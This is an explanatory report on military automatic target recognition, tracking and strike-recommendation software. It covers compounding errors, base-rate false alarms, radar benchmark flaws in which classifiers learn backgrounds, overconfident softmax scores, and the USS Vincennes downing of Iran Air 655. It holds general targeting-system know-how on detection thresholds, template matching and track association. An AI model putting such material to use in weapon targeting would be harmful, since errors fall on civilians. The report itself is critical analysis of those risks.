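# Automatic target recognition that also tracks targets and suggests action, and the risks this brings

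## What it means to recognize, track and suggest action

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that detects objects in sensor data and assigns them to classes such as tank, truck or aircraft. The data may come from a radar, a sonar or an infrared camera. The field uses "target" loosely. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook on ATR, defines it as any object of military interest, including tunnels, commercial vehicles and human activities.

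*Automatic Target Recognition*, a 1986 survey by Bhanu, already described systems that did more than identify objects. They also ranked the objects they found, followed them and picked the point on each for a missile to hit. Bhanu favored taking people out of the process because they were slow and unreliable. The survey also reported that existing systems did well on very small test sets but produced many false alarms in practice, reporting targets where there were none. About a decade later, Ratches et al., in *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition*, still called acceptable autonomous operation out of reach. Their more modest aim was aided target recognition, in which the same software alerts a person, who decides whether the object is a target.

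Machine learning has since widened the range of data the software can use. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift from hand-written rules to training on large amounts of data, and says the same kind of product now draws on video, radar, phone calls and social media posts. This kind of software can now find an object, follow it, rank it against others and suggest what to do about it. US forces used such a system in the war on Iran in 2026.

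### One truck, from warm patch to proposal

Suppose a drone's infrared camera looks down on a country road and a truck drives along it. (The truck is invented, and so are its numbers.)

Detection comes first and means only that something at a given spot may be a target. In the standard design, a fast first stage marks whatever stands out from the background. A classifier then discards the clutter, meaning things that resemble targets, such as a patch of hot ground, and names what remains. Classification assigns the object to a class, such as truck or tank. Identification is narrower and might give the exact model. Engineers do not use these words uniformly, though. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, one program for recognizing people on foot counted a person as "identified" once the software had established that he was carrying a large weapon and not lumber or a farm tool.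 At the gate of a military base, the same word could mean giving the person's name.

None of this establishes whose truck it is. Two armies may drive the same model, and a farmer may own the civilian version. The textbook lets the designers of each test decide whether flagging the civilian version of a military truck counts as a correct detection or a false alarm. That decision affects only the scoring in a test, but flagging the same truck on a real road could endanger the farmer driving it.

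The classifier's raw output is a set of scores, such as 0.55 for army truck, 0.40 for civilian truck and 0.05 for anything else. Some systems pass on only the highest score and its label. Someone has to set the threshold above which a score counts as a detection. A low threshold catches more targets but raises more false alarms. Software that flagged every pixel would find 100% of the targets, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

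The rarity of the targets matters just as much. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road and 10 of them are army trucks. The software catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, or about 50 vehicles, so only 9 of its roughly 59 alerts are correct. The system could truthfully be advertised as finding 90% of targets, but an operator who took that to mean 90% of alerts are correct would be badly wrong. According to the textbook, even an accurate figure predicts future performance only to the extent that the new data resemble the test data.

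Tracking, the next function, means estimating where an object is and where it is going by continually combining predictions with new measurements. The difficult part is data association, which means deciding which measurement belongs to which known object. Suppose our truck drives under some trees with two others, and three trucks come out. If the tracker matches them wrongly, the label it correctly gave our truck is now attached to a different one. Bhanu describes an early remedy for losing sight of a target, in which the tracker "coasts", storing what the target looked like and searching for it again. This worked only if the target kept the same velocity while hidden, so it would fail if the driver stopped under the trees.

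Action suggestion is machine output that proposes what to do, such as whom to strike first, with what and when. It can be as simple as a ranked list with our truck in third place, or it can be a course of action, the military term for a complete proposed plan, which a commander usually sees beside alternatives. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, distinguish software that describes a situation from software that predicts what will happen or recommends what to do. They point out that ranking influences which potential targets the user sees and attends to, even though a list may look closer to description than to advice.

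The ranking also depends on all the earlier steps. Bhanu explains that the systems of the 1980s stored priorities in memory, normally based on the type of target and the probability that the software had classified it correctly. They took the aimpoint from stored data for that class of object. If the software mistook the farmer's truck for an army truck, it would give the truck an army truck's priority and choose an army truck's weak spot as the aimpoint.

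### Where the functions enter the targeting cycle

Military staff are supposed to do a good deal of work between seeing a truck and shooting at it. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes this work, drawing on NATO doctrine and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. NATO divides it into six phases: the commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, they match weapons to them, the commander approves and assigns the targets, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess the result. The mission phase includes a shorter sequence, "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess", which soldiers call the kill chain. The whole cycle can be summarized in five steps.

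| Step | What people do | Where the software enters |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Search sensor data and intelligence for possible targets | Recognition flags and labels the truck; tracking keeps hold of it |
| Confirm | Check the intelligence, the law and the commander's orders | Recognition on a second sensor can support or contradict the label |
| Decide | Rank targets, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm, approve or refuse | Action suggestion ranks the truck, pairs it with a weapon and drafts courses of action |
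| Strike | Release the weapon, or call it off | Tracking updates the position; in an autonomous weapon, recognition triggers the attack |
| Assess | Judge what the weapon hit and whether it had the intended effect | Recognition compares images from before and after |

"Confirm" covers two checks. Target vetting checks whether the intelligence on a proposed target is accurate, including whether the target still has the function recorded in its file. Validation checks whether attacking it would serve the commander's aims and be lawful. A target can pass validation based on an outdated file, so staff have to keep updating the intelligence. Ekelhof warns that skipping vetting can lead to attacks on the wrong target and violations of the laws of war.

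Analyzing an enemy's whole fuel or air defense system can take months, but a 2003 strike in Baghdad left only about an hour for any checking. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) recounts that on April 7 someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein at about 2 p.m., commanders diverted a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 there was a large crater. Hussein survived, and American soldiers captured him eight months later.

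Ekelhof concludes from the cycle that target selection happens mostly during target development, before anyone launches a weapon. This seems right, and people who argue publicly about "killer robots" tend to miss it. By one estimate she cites, intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of targeting. Software that never controls a weapon can therefore influence who is killed. She leaves out self-defense, where a crew facing an incoming missile has no time for an elaborate process.

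### Advice, autonomy and the two loops

A decision-support system informs or advises people on the use of force but does not itself release a weapon. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. If an autonomous weapon mistakes the farmer's truck for an army truck, it attacks unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, a person must still believe the output and act on it before the mistake causes harm. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk direct for autonomous weapons and indirect for decision-support systems.

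A weapon does not have to be sophisticated to count as autonomous. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross counts land mines as autonomous weapons because a mine goes off in response to whatever disturbs it. The paper does not count a missile that merely locks on to a target chosen beforehand, and it sets aside decision-support tools.

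Some real equipment fits more than one category. One setting switches the American Patriot air defense missile between a manual mode, in which the operator decides to engage, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages without the operator. Wood and colleagues describe another mixed case, "last mile" autonomy, where software can complete an attack if the weapon loses its link to the operator.

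Two phrases describe the person's role. With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces one official version to a 2012 Pentagon definition, under which a human operator must select and authorize the specific targets. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. Decision support puts a person in the loop by design. The ICRC reports that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human operator who supervises them and can intervene.

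Phrases such as "in the loop" suggest more human control than they guarantee. According to the Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice*, people who use them often fail to define which loop they mean. An officer who quickly approves a list of a hundred targets is in a loop, and so is an operator who studies one truck for an hour. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the Middle East, wrote that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted in Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). That may well be true, but it leaves open how much of the choice software had already made before the final decision.

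A human on the loop is in an even weaker position, because the system acts unless they intervene. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that such supervision becomes rubber-stamping under realistic conditions. Part of that argument rests on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what it fails to flag, and experiments can test that part.

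### How errors pass from one stage to the next

Give each function a respectable record. Recognition is right 90% of the time, tracking 95% and the proposed action 90%. Suppose the errors are independent, so that a failure at one stage makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. Then the chance that all three are right is the product:

0.90 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.7695

About 77 trucks in 100 are handled without a mistake, and the other 23 involve at least one. Missile engineers use the same kind of calculation. *Definitions and Performance Measures* gives the probability of a kill with a single shot as the product of four factors: the probability of detecting the target, the probability of hitting it, the reliability of the missile and the reliability of the weapon. Each factor below one lowers the result.

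But the errors are often not independent. If the three success rates stay the same and the errors can coincide in any pattern, the share of faultless cases could be anywhere from 75% to 90%. It reaches 90% when every tracking error and every bad proposal falls on a truck that the recognition software had already got wrong. The system still makes as many mistakes as before, but they affect 10 trucks in 100 instead of about 23, and no later stage catches them.

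For example, a classifier might give a farmer's truck a score of 0.55 for "army truck". If the system passes on the label without the score, the next stage treats a guess as a fact. The tracker then follows the truck perfectly, and the planning software proposes a missile that works against army trucks. Tracking and planning would each pass a separate test, yet the resulting plan would kill a farmer. A shared cause can do similar damage. If one camera feeds both recognition and tracking, dust in the air degrades both at once.

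The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf told Democracy Now! in August 2026 that the systems along the kill chain each have very low reliability and accuracy, and that they feed into one another. Feeding one system's output into the next can be a problem even when each system is fairly reliable, since the 77% above came from rates that would look decent on their own.

Information from a separate source helps catch a system's mistakes. In a hypothetical operation described in Small Wars Journal, software flags a convoy as hostile with 92% confidence and recommends an attack, and the operators accept. Moments before the weapon's release, a separate intelligence cell learns from delayed voice messages that the convoy is allied troops in unmarked vehicles. The cell can catch the mistake because it relies on those messages rather than the software's label. A second officer at the same screen might have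 added little beyond another approval.

### Three questions for every case

How much is left for a person to do depends heavily on whether the machine outputs a box around a truck, a score, a ranked list or a drafted strike plan. Wording and layout matter too. Wood and colleagues note that the way a system presents its recommendation can predispose people to accept it, even when the decision formally remains theirs.

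A person's approval is a meaningful check if they could see the underlying image, had another source to compare it with, and had time to say no. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that an operator who cannot explain why the system made a recommendation cannot validate the target, and that someone with only seconds to veto a machine's decision no longer has true control.

In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC said that the people using a system must comply with the law and that the system cannot do it for them. Responsibility for the strike on the farmer's truck could still fall on the operator who approved it, the officer who allowed lax vetting, the commander who accepted the threshold, or the company that trained the classifier on roads from another region.

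## Radar target recognition in the laboratory and in the field

For more than 25 years, researchers have tested radar target recognition mainly on one set of images, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). The US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, produced it in the 1990s by flying a radar past military vehicles. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies in the field still rely on it. The best software now correctly identifies about 99% of the vehicles in MSTAR's standard test, but the accuracy of similar software can fall below 30% when the vehicles are seen from a new angle or in a new place.

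### How a radar image becomes a label

The images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works at night and in any weather. An aircraft sends radar pulses and records their echoes from many positions along its path. Software combines the echoes into one image, as though a single antenna as long as the flight path had taken it. Each pixel holds information about the energy and timing of the echo, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). The image looks little like a photograph. The inside corner of a truck bed appears as a bright point, tall objects cast radar shadows, and a grain called speckle covers everything. MSTAR images have a resolution of 0.3 meters, so a seven-meter tank is only about 23 distinguishable points long.

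The radar image also depends on the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar points down, and the azimuth, which is the side of the vehicle that faces the radar. Even fairly small changes in either angle can alter which parts of a vehicle reflect most strongly, according to *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025).

Novak, Owirka and colleagues (1997), in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP*, describe a recognizer that Lincoln Laboratory built for such images. A detector first picks out spots much brighter than their surroundings and cuts a small image, or "chip", around each one. The next stage measures features such as size and shape and discards chips that look like clutter. A matcher then compares each remaining chip with stored templates, 72 for each vehicle type, so that there is one for every 5° around the vehicle. The comparison is a mean squared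 error:

error = average over all pixels of (chip pixel − template pixel)²

The software labels the vehicle as the type with the smallest error and converts that error into a confidence value. If no type matches well, it should label the vehicle "unknown". Novak and colleagues ran the whole chain on 1,528 images of targets and about 30 square kilometers of ground without targets, at a coarser resolution of one meter.

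| After this stage | Targets still caught | False alarms in 30 km² | False alarms per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright-spot detector | 95% | 905 | 30 |
| Clutter rejection | 90% | 30 | 1 |
| Template matching | 80% | 3 | 0.1 |

Each stage removed most of the remaining false alarms but also lost some real targets. "Caught" means only that the software kept the target. In a separate test at this resolution, the matcher gave the right output for just 70% of vehicle images.

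According to the same article, the radar on a Global Hawk drone would cover 140,000 square kilometers a day at this resolution. One false alarm per ten square kilometers would therefore mean 14,000 false alarms a day. The complete system had extra filters that the test left out, such as a comparison with earlier images of the same place, so the real number would presumably have been lower. It would still have been far too high for anyone to attack whatever the software flagged.

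Novak and colleagues' system sent each label to human analysts, along with the confidence value, the image chip and the templates that matched it best. The analysts could also order a second, sharper radar image. Because they could examine the evidence and ask for more, their approval was a meaningful check. But the system was also meant to speed up the work. Seven analysts and a supervisor normally needed about thirty minutes to produce a target report, and the new system was supposed to let two analysts and a supervisor do it in five.

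Neural networks have since largely replaced the templates. Engineers give a network thousands of labeled chips, and a training procedure adjusts its weights until it outputs the right label for most of them. The engineers don't specify which parts of the picture to use, so the network can rely on anything that separates the classes in the training images, whether or not it belongs to the vehicle.

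### The standard test and its limits

In the standard MSTAR test, researchers train a classifier to recognize ten types of vehicle, including tanks, armored personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. They train it on radar images taken at a depression angle of 17° and test it on images taken at 15°. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, ran this test on a modern network, using 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. The network classified 99.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

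A difference of two degrees is very small. The test is also easy because every chip contains one of the ten vehicles, already centered, so the software never has to find a vehicle or reject an empty field or a farmer's truck. A score of 99% therefore doesn't measure how often the software would raise false alarms.

Researchers have long had harder tests. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) uses several, in which the test images are taken at angles of 30° or 45°, show a different version of the same vehicle, or contain added noise. In 1997, Novak and colleagues had already built templates from one T-72 tank and tested them on two others. One lacked the skirts along its sides, and the software recognized it in 247 of 251 images. The other carried fuel drums on the back, and the software labeled 39 of its 255 images "unknown".

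When the software labels a tank "unknown", the side using it misses a target, but bystanders are not harmed. Misidentifying a vehicle is more dangerous. Novak and colleagues also tested the software on a Humvee, for which it had no templates, and found that it made more false identifications when the images were blurrier. At the sharpest resolution, it correctly rejected 187 of 244 images and labeled 37 as an M113 armored personnel carrier. At one meter, it rejected only 22 and labeled 145 as an M113.

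### Scores with the vehicle removed

*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) points out that MSTAR's makers often imaged all the examples of a class against the same background. A network trained on MSTAR can therefore learn to identify a tank by the ground around it.

Shaya tested how well a network could identify vehicles from the surrounding ground alone by blanking out a large square in the middle of every chip, in both training and testing. This left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. The network still named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. When Shaya instead kept only the square containing the vehicle, accuracy was 98.5%.

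This leaves open whether a network relies on the vehicle or the background when it has both. In a 2021 experiment that Shaya summarizes, Belloni and colleagues tested a classifier that had trained on whole chips and was 98% accurate. Removing the background cut its accuracy to 33%, and hiding the vehicle cut it to 27%. The blanking itself probably caused some of both drops, since the classifier had not trained on chips with parts missing. Still, the background seems to have mattered almost as much as the vehicle.

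Schumacher and colleagues had already warned in 2004 and 2005 that recognizers were exploiting the shared background. The warning was easy to ignore because, as *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) explains, the training and test images share a background, so a network that memorizes it loses almost nothing on the standard test. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, listed the flaw and described MSTAR as the standard benchmark in the same passage.

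Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, built ATRNet-STAR to replace it. They flew a radar on a drone around 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. The collection has 194,324 images, although Shaya notes that this counts each picture twice, in two coordinate systems. Liu and colleagues then tested ten recognition methods on the images, a task where guessing would score 2.5%. They first split the images at random between training and testing, then ran tests in which one condition differed between the two.

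| What changed between training and test | Best accuracy of the ten methods |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarization, the orientation of the radar waves | 84.6% |
| Depression angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60° | 43.1% |
| Scene: trained on open ground, tested among buildings and trees | 33.6% |
| Azimuth: trained on one sixth of the circle, tested on the rest | 29.0% |

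The networks performed fairly well when the radar signal changed but badly when the place or viewpoint changed. An army can choose its radar, but it has much less control over where enemy vehicles are. Scores on the random split, the easier test, were also a poor guide to which method would work best in new scenes. SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, had the top score on the random split, 96.4%, but scored only 19.5% in new scenes. The method that did best in new scenes had scored 89.1% on the random split.

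Liu and colleagues suspected that the background caused the failure in new scenes, and Shaya's experiments show they were partly right. On the random split, a network still scored 63.3% with the vehicle removed. In new scenes, a network given the whole chip scored 22.8%, and one given only a crop around the vehicle scored 30.8%. Removing the background helped because what the network had learned about the ground was misleading in new scenes.

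But 30.8% is still a terrible score, and the background outside the square can't explain it. Some of the remaining errors may come from the strip of ground that Shaya's square left around most vehicles. Liu and colleagues show that buildings and trees also change the radar image of the vehicle itself by blocking part of the echo or adding echoes of their own, which tighter cropping would not fix.

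In Shaya's tests, a network pretrained on radar images, SARATR-X, relied more on the background than one pretrained on ordinary photographs. Radar pretraining might have been expected to steer it toward the vehicle instead. Both networks scored 99.1% on the standard MSTAR test, so a buyer comparing only those scores could not detect the difference. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the other network 73.3%.

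### Gaps in the library

A military recognizer depends on a library of reference images, and no library shows every vehicle from every angle. Shaya used ATRNet-STAR to measure how much such gaps reduce accuracy, training each network on the same number of images and varying only the depression angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°.

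Spreading the same number of training images over more angles did not help. In a test at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0% accuracy. Splitting the images between 30° and 60° gave 71.3%, while splitting them between 30° and 15° gave 63.9%, because the images taken at 15° would have been more useful at 30°.

Shaya did not test whether more training images would help, but comparing the two studies gives a rough answer. Both trained the same type of network only on images taken at 15°, and Liu and colleagues used nearly three times as many. They got 63.2% at 30°, against Shaya's 54.6%, and 21.3% at 60°, against 22.4%. The training methods and test images differed somewhat, so small differences mean little, but adding more images taken at 15° apparently does not improve recognition at 60°.

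The most worrying result concerns a nearly complete library. Shaya trained networks on images of all 40 types at 15°, but included 60° images for only 30 of them. For the other ten types, accuracy at 60° was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no type had 60° training images. Filling most of the library therefore made recognition worse for the vehicles still missing from it. The networks assigned 89.5% of the images of missing types to one of the 30 types in the library. Shaya's explanation is that the networks had come to associate the look of a steep view with the types they were trained on at that angle.

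Meanwhile the 30 well-covered types scored 68.6% at 60°, so a user who checked the system only on those would think it worked tolerably well. An army's library is likely to cover military vehicles well and local buses and farm trucks badly. If the same effect holds for such a library, the system would tend to identify a bus seen from an unfamiliar angle as a military vehicle. This case matters most for civilians, but as far as these studies show, nobody has published that experiment with a real military library.

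Shaya proposes a simple precaution. The system always has its own viewing angle, so it can calculate the distance to the nearest library image for each candidate type and pass the decision to an analyst when the distance is large. This seems clearly worth doing, but it would not catch a vehicle missing from the library. It also requires an analyst, who may be unreachable when a drone has lost its radio link and is recognizing targets on board.

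### Confidence and accuracy

A recognizer reports a confidence value with its labels, but this value often doesn't fall when the software is given inputs it can't classify reliably. Operators therefore can't rely on ignoring low-confidence labels to avoid errors.

The reason lies partly in how networks usually calculate it. A network produces a raw score z for each class it knows, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages:

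confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + … + e^(zₙ))

The percentages always add up to 100, with no share for "none of these". Suppose a network is trained on three classes and gives them raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 for an object. The formula turns the first score into 79%. If another object fits all three classes much worse and the scores are −8, −10 and −10, the first class still gets 79%, because only the differences between the scores count. An object that resembles nothing in the library can therefore receive the same confidence as a good match.

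*Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery* (2024) describes a network trained on five of the ten vehicle types in the MSTAR dataset and then tested on all ten. The network's highest softmax score did not reliably separate the five types it had trained on from the five it had not. The paper also warns that a method that detects unfamiliar vehicles well in one setting may fail with a different set of unfamiliar vehicles. This is a problem because nobody can list in advance every vehicle the system might encounter.

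The US Air Force ran into the same problem. In December 2021, Air & Space Forces Magazine (2021) repeated an account by Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official, of an experimental recognizer for missiles. According to the original report, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the software at first performed well on data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle. It then received data from another sensor, which was looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead, and Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

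Simpson was more bothered by the system's confidence than by its low accuracy. "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time," he said. An operator who trusted that figure would expect 10 of every 100 labels to be wrong, when in fact 75 would be.

Simpson did not give the number of trials or name the type of sensor. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so his account doesn't show which change reduced accuracy. Still, the drop is about as large as the radar experiments suggest a large change of angle would cause. Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test. The same article gives figures for a system in use, the Pentagon's Project Maven. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such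 as bad weather.

"We fed it the wrong training data," said Simpson, who did not blame the software. His description of the cause is fair, and it makes the people who chose the data responsible. The right data is hard to get. A company building driverless cars can send out more cars to film pedestrians, but the Air Force cannot photograph Russian or Chinese missiles from every angle whenever it likes. Researchers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images. Shaya cautions that simulated radar images still differ from measured ones, so a network could learn the quirks of the simulation just as it learned the grass in MSTAR's images.

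### How many alerts are right

Even if a recognizer performs in the field exactly as it did in the laboratory, most of its alerts can be wrong when targets are rare, as with the army trucks on the country road.

Say there are 10,000 vehicles in a region and 100 of them are missile launchers. The system catches 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 5% of everything else. That gives 95 correct alerts and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 wrong ones, so only 95 of 590 alerts, or about 16%, are right. The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

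share of alerts that are right = (d × p) ÷ (d × p + f × (1 − p))

Here d is the share of launchers that the system catches, f is the share of other vehicles that it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all vehicles that are launchers. With targets this rare, cutting false alarms raises the share of alerts that are correct far more than catching the last few launchers does. If the system caught every launcher, that share would rise only from 16% to 17%. If it still caught 95% but the false alarm rate fell from 5% to 1%, the share would rise to 49%.

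The formula also shows how much less reliable alerts could become in a new place. If unfamiliar ground doubled the false alarm rate to 10%, fewer than 9% of alerts would be correct. If the false alarm rate stayed the same but only 10 of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, about 2% would be correct. The operator would see the same screen and the same confidence values in each case.

Checking alerts with a second sensor can help a great deal if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. If it had the same error rates and checked all 590 alerts, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 launchers and about 25 of the 495 other vehicles, so 78% of the confirmed alerts would be right. A second network trained on the same images would help much less. If the first network flagged those 495 vehicles because they stood on the kind of ground where launchers stood in the training images, the second would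 probably flag most of them again.

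## Air defense systems that track and classify aircraft

Air defense systems track aircraft and missiles, classify them largely by how they move and the signals they send back, and prompt their crews through the steps of an attack. Navies and armies have used such systems for decades. On July 3, 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* used one to shoot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen.

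### Predict, measure, correct

A radar measures a series of separate positions, each slightly wrong, and tracking software turns them into a path by repeating three steps.

Suppose an aircraft is 1,200 meters from the radar and approaching at 200 meters per second. The software predicts that one second later it will be 1,000 meters away. The radar then measures 1,040 meters. Either figure could be off, so the software moves its estimate part of the way from the prediction toward the measurement:

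new estimate = prediction + weight × (measurement − prediction)

With a weight of 0.25, the new distance estimate is 1,000 + 0.25 × 40 = 1,010 meters. The software corrects the speed in the same way. The aircraft seems to be approaching a little more slowly than expected, so the software might lower its speed estimate to 196 meters per second. Its next prediction would be 1,010 − 196 = 814 meters.

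The weight depends on how reliable the prediction is compared with the radar. A standard method, the Kalman filter, calculates it from the variance of each, meaning the average squared error:

weight = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + measurement variance)

If the prediction has a variance of 100 and the measurement has a variance of 300, the measurement gets a weight of 0.25. If the radar loses the aircraft for a few seconds, the prediction gets worse. If its variance grows to 900, the weight rises to 0.75, and the same measurement would move the estimate to 1,030 meters. After a gap, the software therefore relies mostly on the next measurement it accepts, even if that measurement came from a different aircraft.

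A simple method of data association chooses the set of matches with the smallest total distance between predicted and measured positions. This works well when aircraft are far apart, but it can fail when they cross paths. For example, the software might predict altitudes of 5,000 meters for an airliner and 5,100 for a fighter, while the radar measures the airliner at 5,070 and the fighter at 5,030. The correct matches are off by 70 meters each, or 140 in total, and the swapped matches are off by 30 each, or 60 in total. The software therefore chooses the swapped matches and switches the two aircraft's labels. If both aircraft turn at about that moment, the software may never detect the mistake from later measurements.

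When ships share radar data, two of them may track the same aircraft, and the software also has to determine that their reports describe one object. The software on the *Vincennes* did this correctly with Flight 655, but how it did so may still have confused the crew.

### The *Vincennes* and Flight 655

The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a combat system that linked a long-range radar to computers and missiles. Aegis could build tracks for several hundred objects almost at once and classify some of them, according to Dotterway's Naval Postgraduate School thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992). One rule on board automatically labeled unidentified aircraft "assumed enemy" if they flew above 55,000 feet at 1,150 knots or more, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

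Flight 655 was an Airbus climbing to 14,000 feet, far too low and slow for that rule to apply, so people classified it. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force shared with airlines, and crews had standing orders to treat every aircraft from Iran as "unknown, assumed enemy". The *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats at the time. The first missile hit 7 minutes and 8 seconds after the ship's radar detected the airliner.

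The *Vincennes* first gave the airliner track number 4474. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, reported the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis matched the two reports, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. Dotterway notes that nothing alerted the operators to the change. About three minutes later, a British ship sent out the number 4474 for a friendly attack plane more than 100 nautical miles away.

Meanwhile an operator had mistaken the airliner for a fighter. Military and civilian aircraft carry a transponder that replies to a radio query with a code, a system called "identification friend or foe" (IFF). Flight 655 replied only in Mode III, which both kinds of aircraft use. But the operator also saw a reply in Mode II, a military mode, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that he had selected the airliner on his screen while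 his IFF equipment was still set to receive replies from the area around the airport. The equipment did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, and he left it set to that area for almost 90 seconds. A military plane on the ground had probably sent the Mode II reply.

This was also a data association error, to which both a person and a badly designed console contributed. The operator announced an F-14, and another crew member attached that label to the track on the ship's large displays. Anyone who looked at them then saw "F-14" with no sign that the label was based on a single brief signal.

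The four large displays showed each aircraft's position, course, speed and label, but its current altitude appeared only as a number on a small readout at each console. When the airliner was about 12 to 15 miles away, the operator serving as tactical information coordinator began reporting that it was descending, though it was still climbing. Captain William Rogers's main air warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the readout in front of him. He later said he "had no reason to doubt" the people who had made them.

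The computers recorded what the radar had measured, and the ship's own report, sent later that day, differed from it in almost every detail.

| | Recorded data at missile launch | The ship's report |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| IFF replies | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |

Flight 655 passed through 7,800 feet as it fell into the sea, about half a minute after the missiles hit. The inquiry concluded that at least one crew member was remembering the altitude from that moment. The crew's version reached the public first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially said the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor, when in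 fact it had been climbing inside it.

### Why the crew reported a dive

Navy medical experts who advised the inquiry blamed stress and what they called "scenario fulfillment". Once the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14 attack, he may have unconsciously changed the data to fit. The inquiry also suggested a simpler mistake, since the distance to the aircraft really was falling. The coordinator may have read out distances that others took for altitudes, or confused the two numbers himself.

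Rogers gave Dotterway a different explanation. When the airliner was about 20 miles away, he asked, "What is 4474 doing?" He did not know that the airliner's number had changed. Someone typed in 4474 and got the data for the distant attack plane, which was descending and speeding up. Selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen would have brought up the right aircraft. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's history office, presents this version as fact.

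The inquiry stated that no track "crossover" had occurred, but it ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, whereas Rogers's explanation depends on the reuse of 4474. The inquiry's own timeline lends his explanation some support. It shows that, at about the right time, an operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got an aircraft 110 miles away, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots.

So the wrong aircraft's data did appear on at least one console. The rest of the explanation is weaker, because Rogers had an obvious interest in it and nobody identified the person who answered him. The mix-up may have started the belief in a dive, but it does not explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent as the airliner came within 11 miles. Dotterway supports Rogers on this point but still calls the track number "one small piece of a complex puzzle".

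David Carlson, captain of the *Sides*, a smaller ship without Aegis, correctly judged the aircraft to be an airliner because it was climbing steadily and he detected no fighter radar. According to Cox, he assumed that the *Vincennes* had better information than he did and kept his assessment to himself. On the *Vincennes*, an officer jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him, and the crew carried on.

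The inquiry found no negligence by anyone in the Navy. It concluded that Rogers had acted prudently on the information he had, and that Iran shared responsibility for letting an airliner fly over a battle. Crowe assigned Iran the principal responsibility. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last false report, that the aircraft was descending, might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered radio warnings and was labeled "assumed hostile" by default.

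The Navy punished nobody, and Rogers later received a medal. This seems too generous to him. Cox writes that Rogers had taken his ship into Iranian waters, against standing orders, chasing boats that were not attacking merchant ships at the time. An Iranian boat had fired near his helicopter, probably as a warning. Rogers had very little time to judge the aircraft, partly because of his own decisions.

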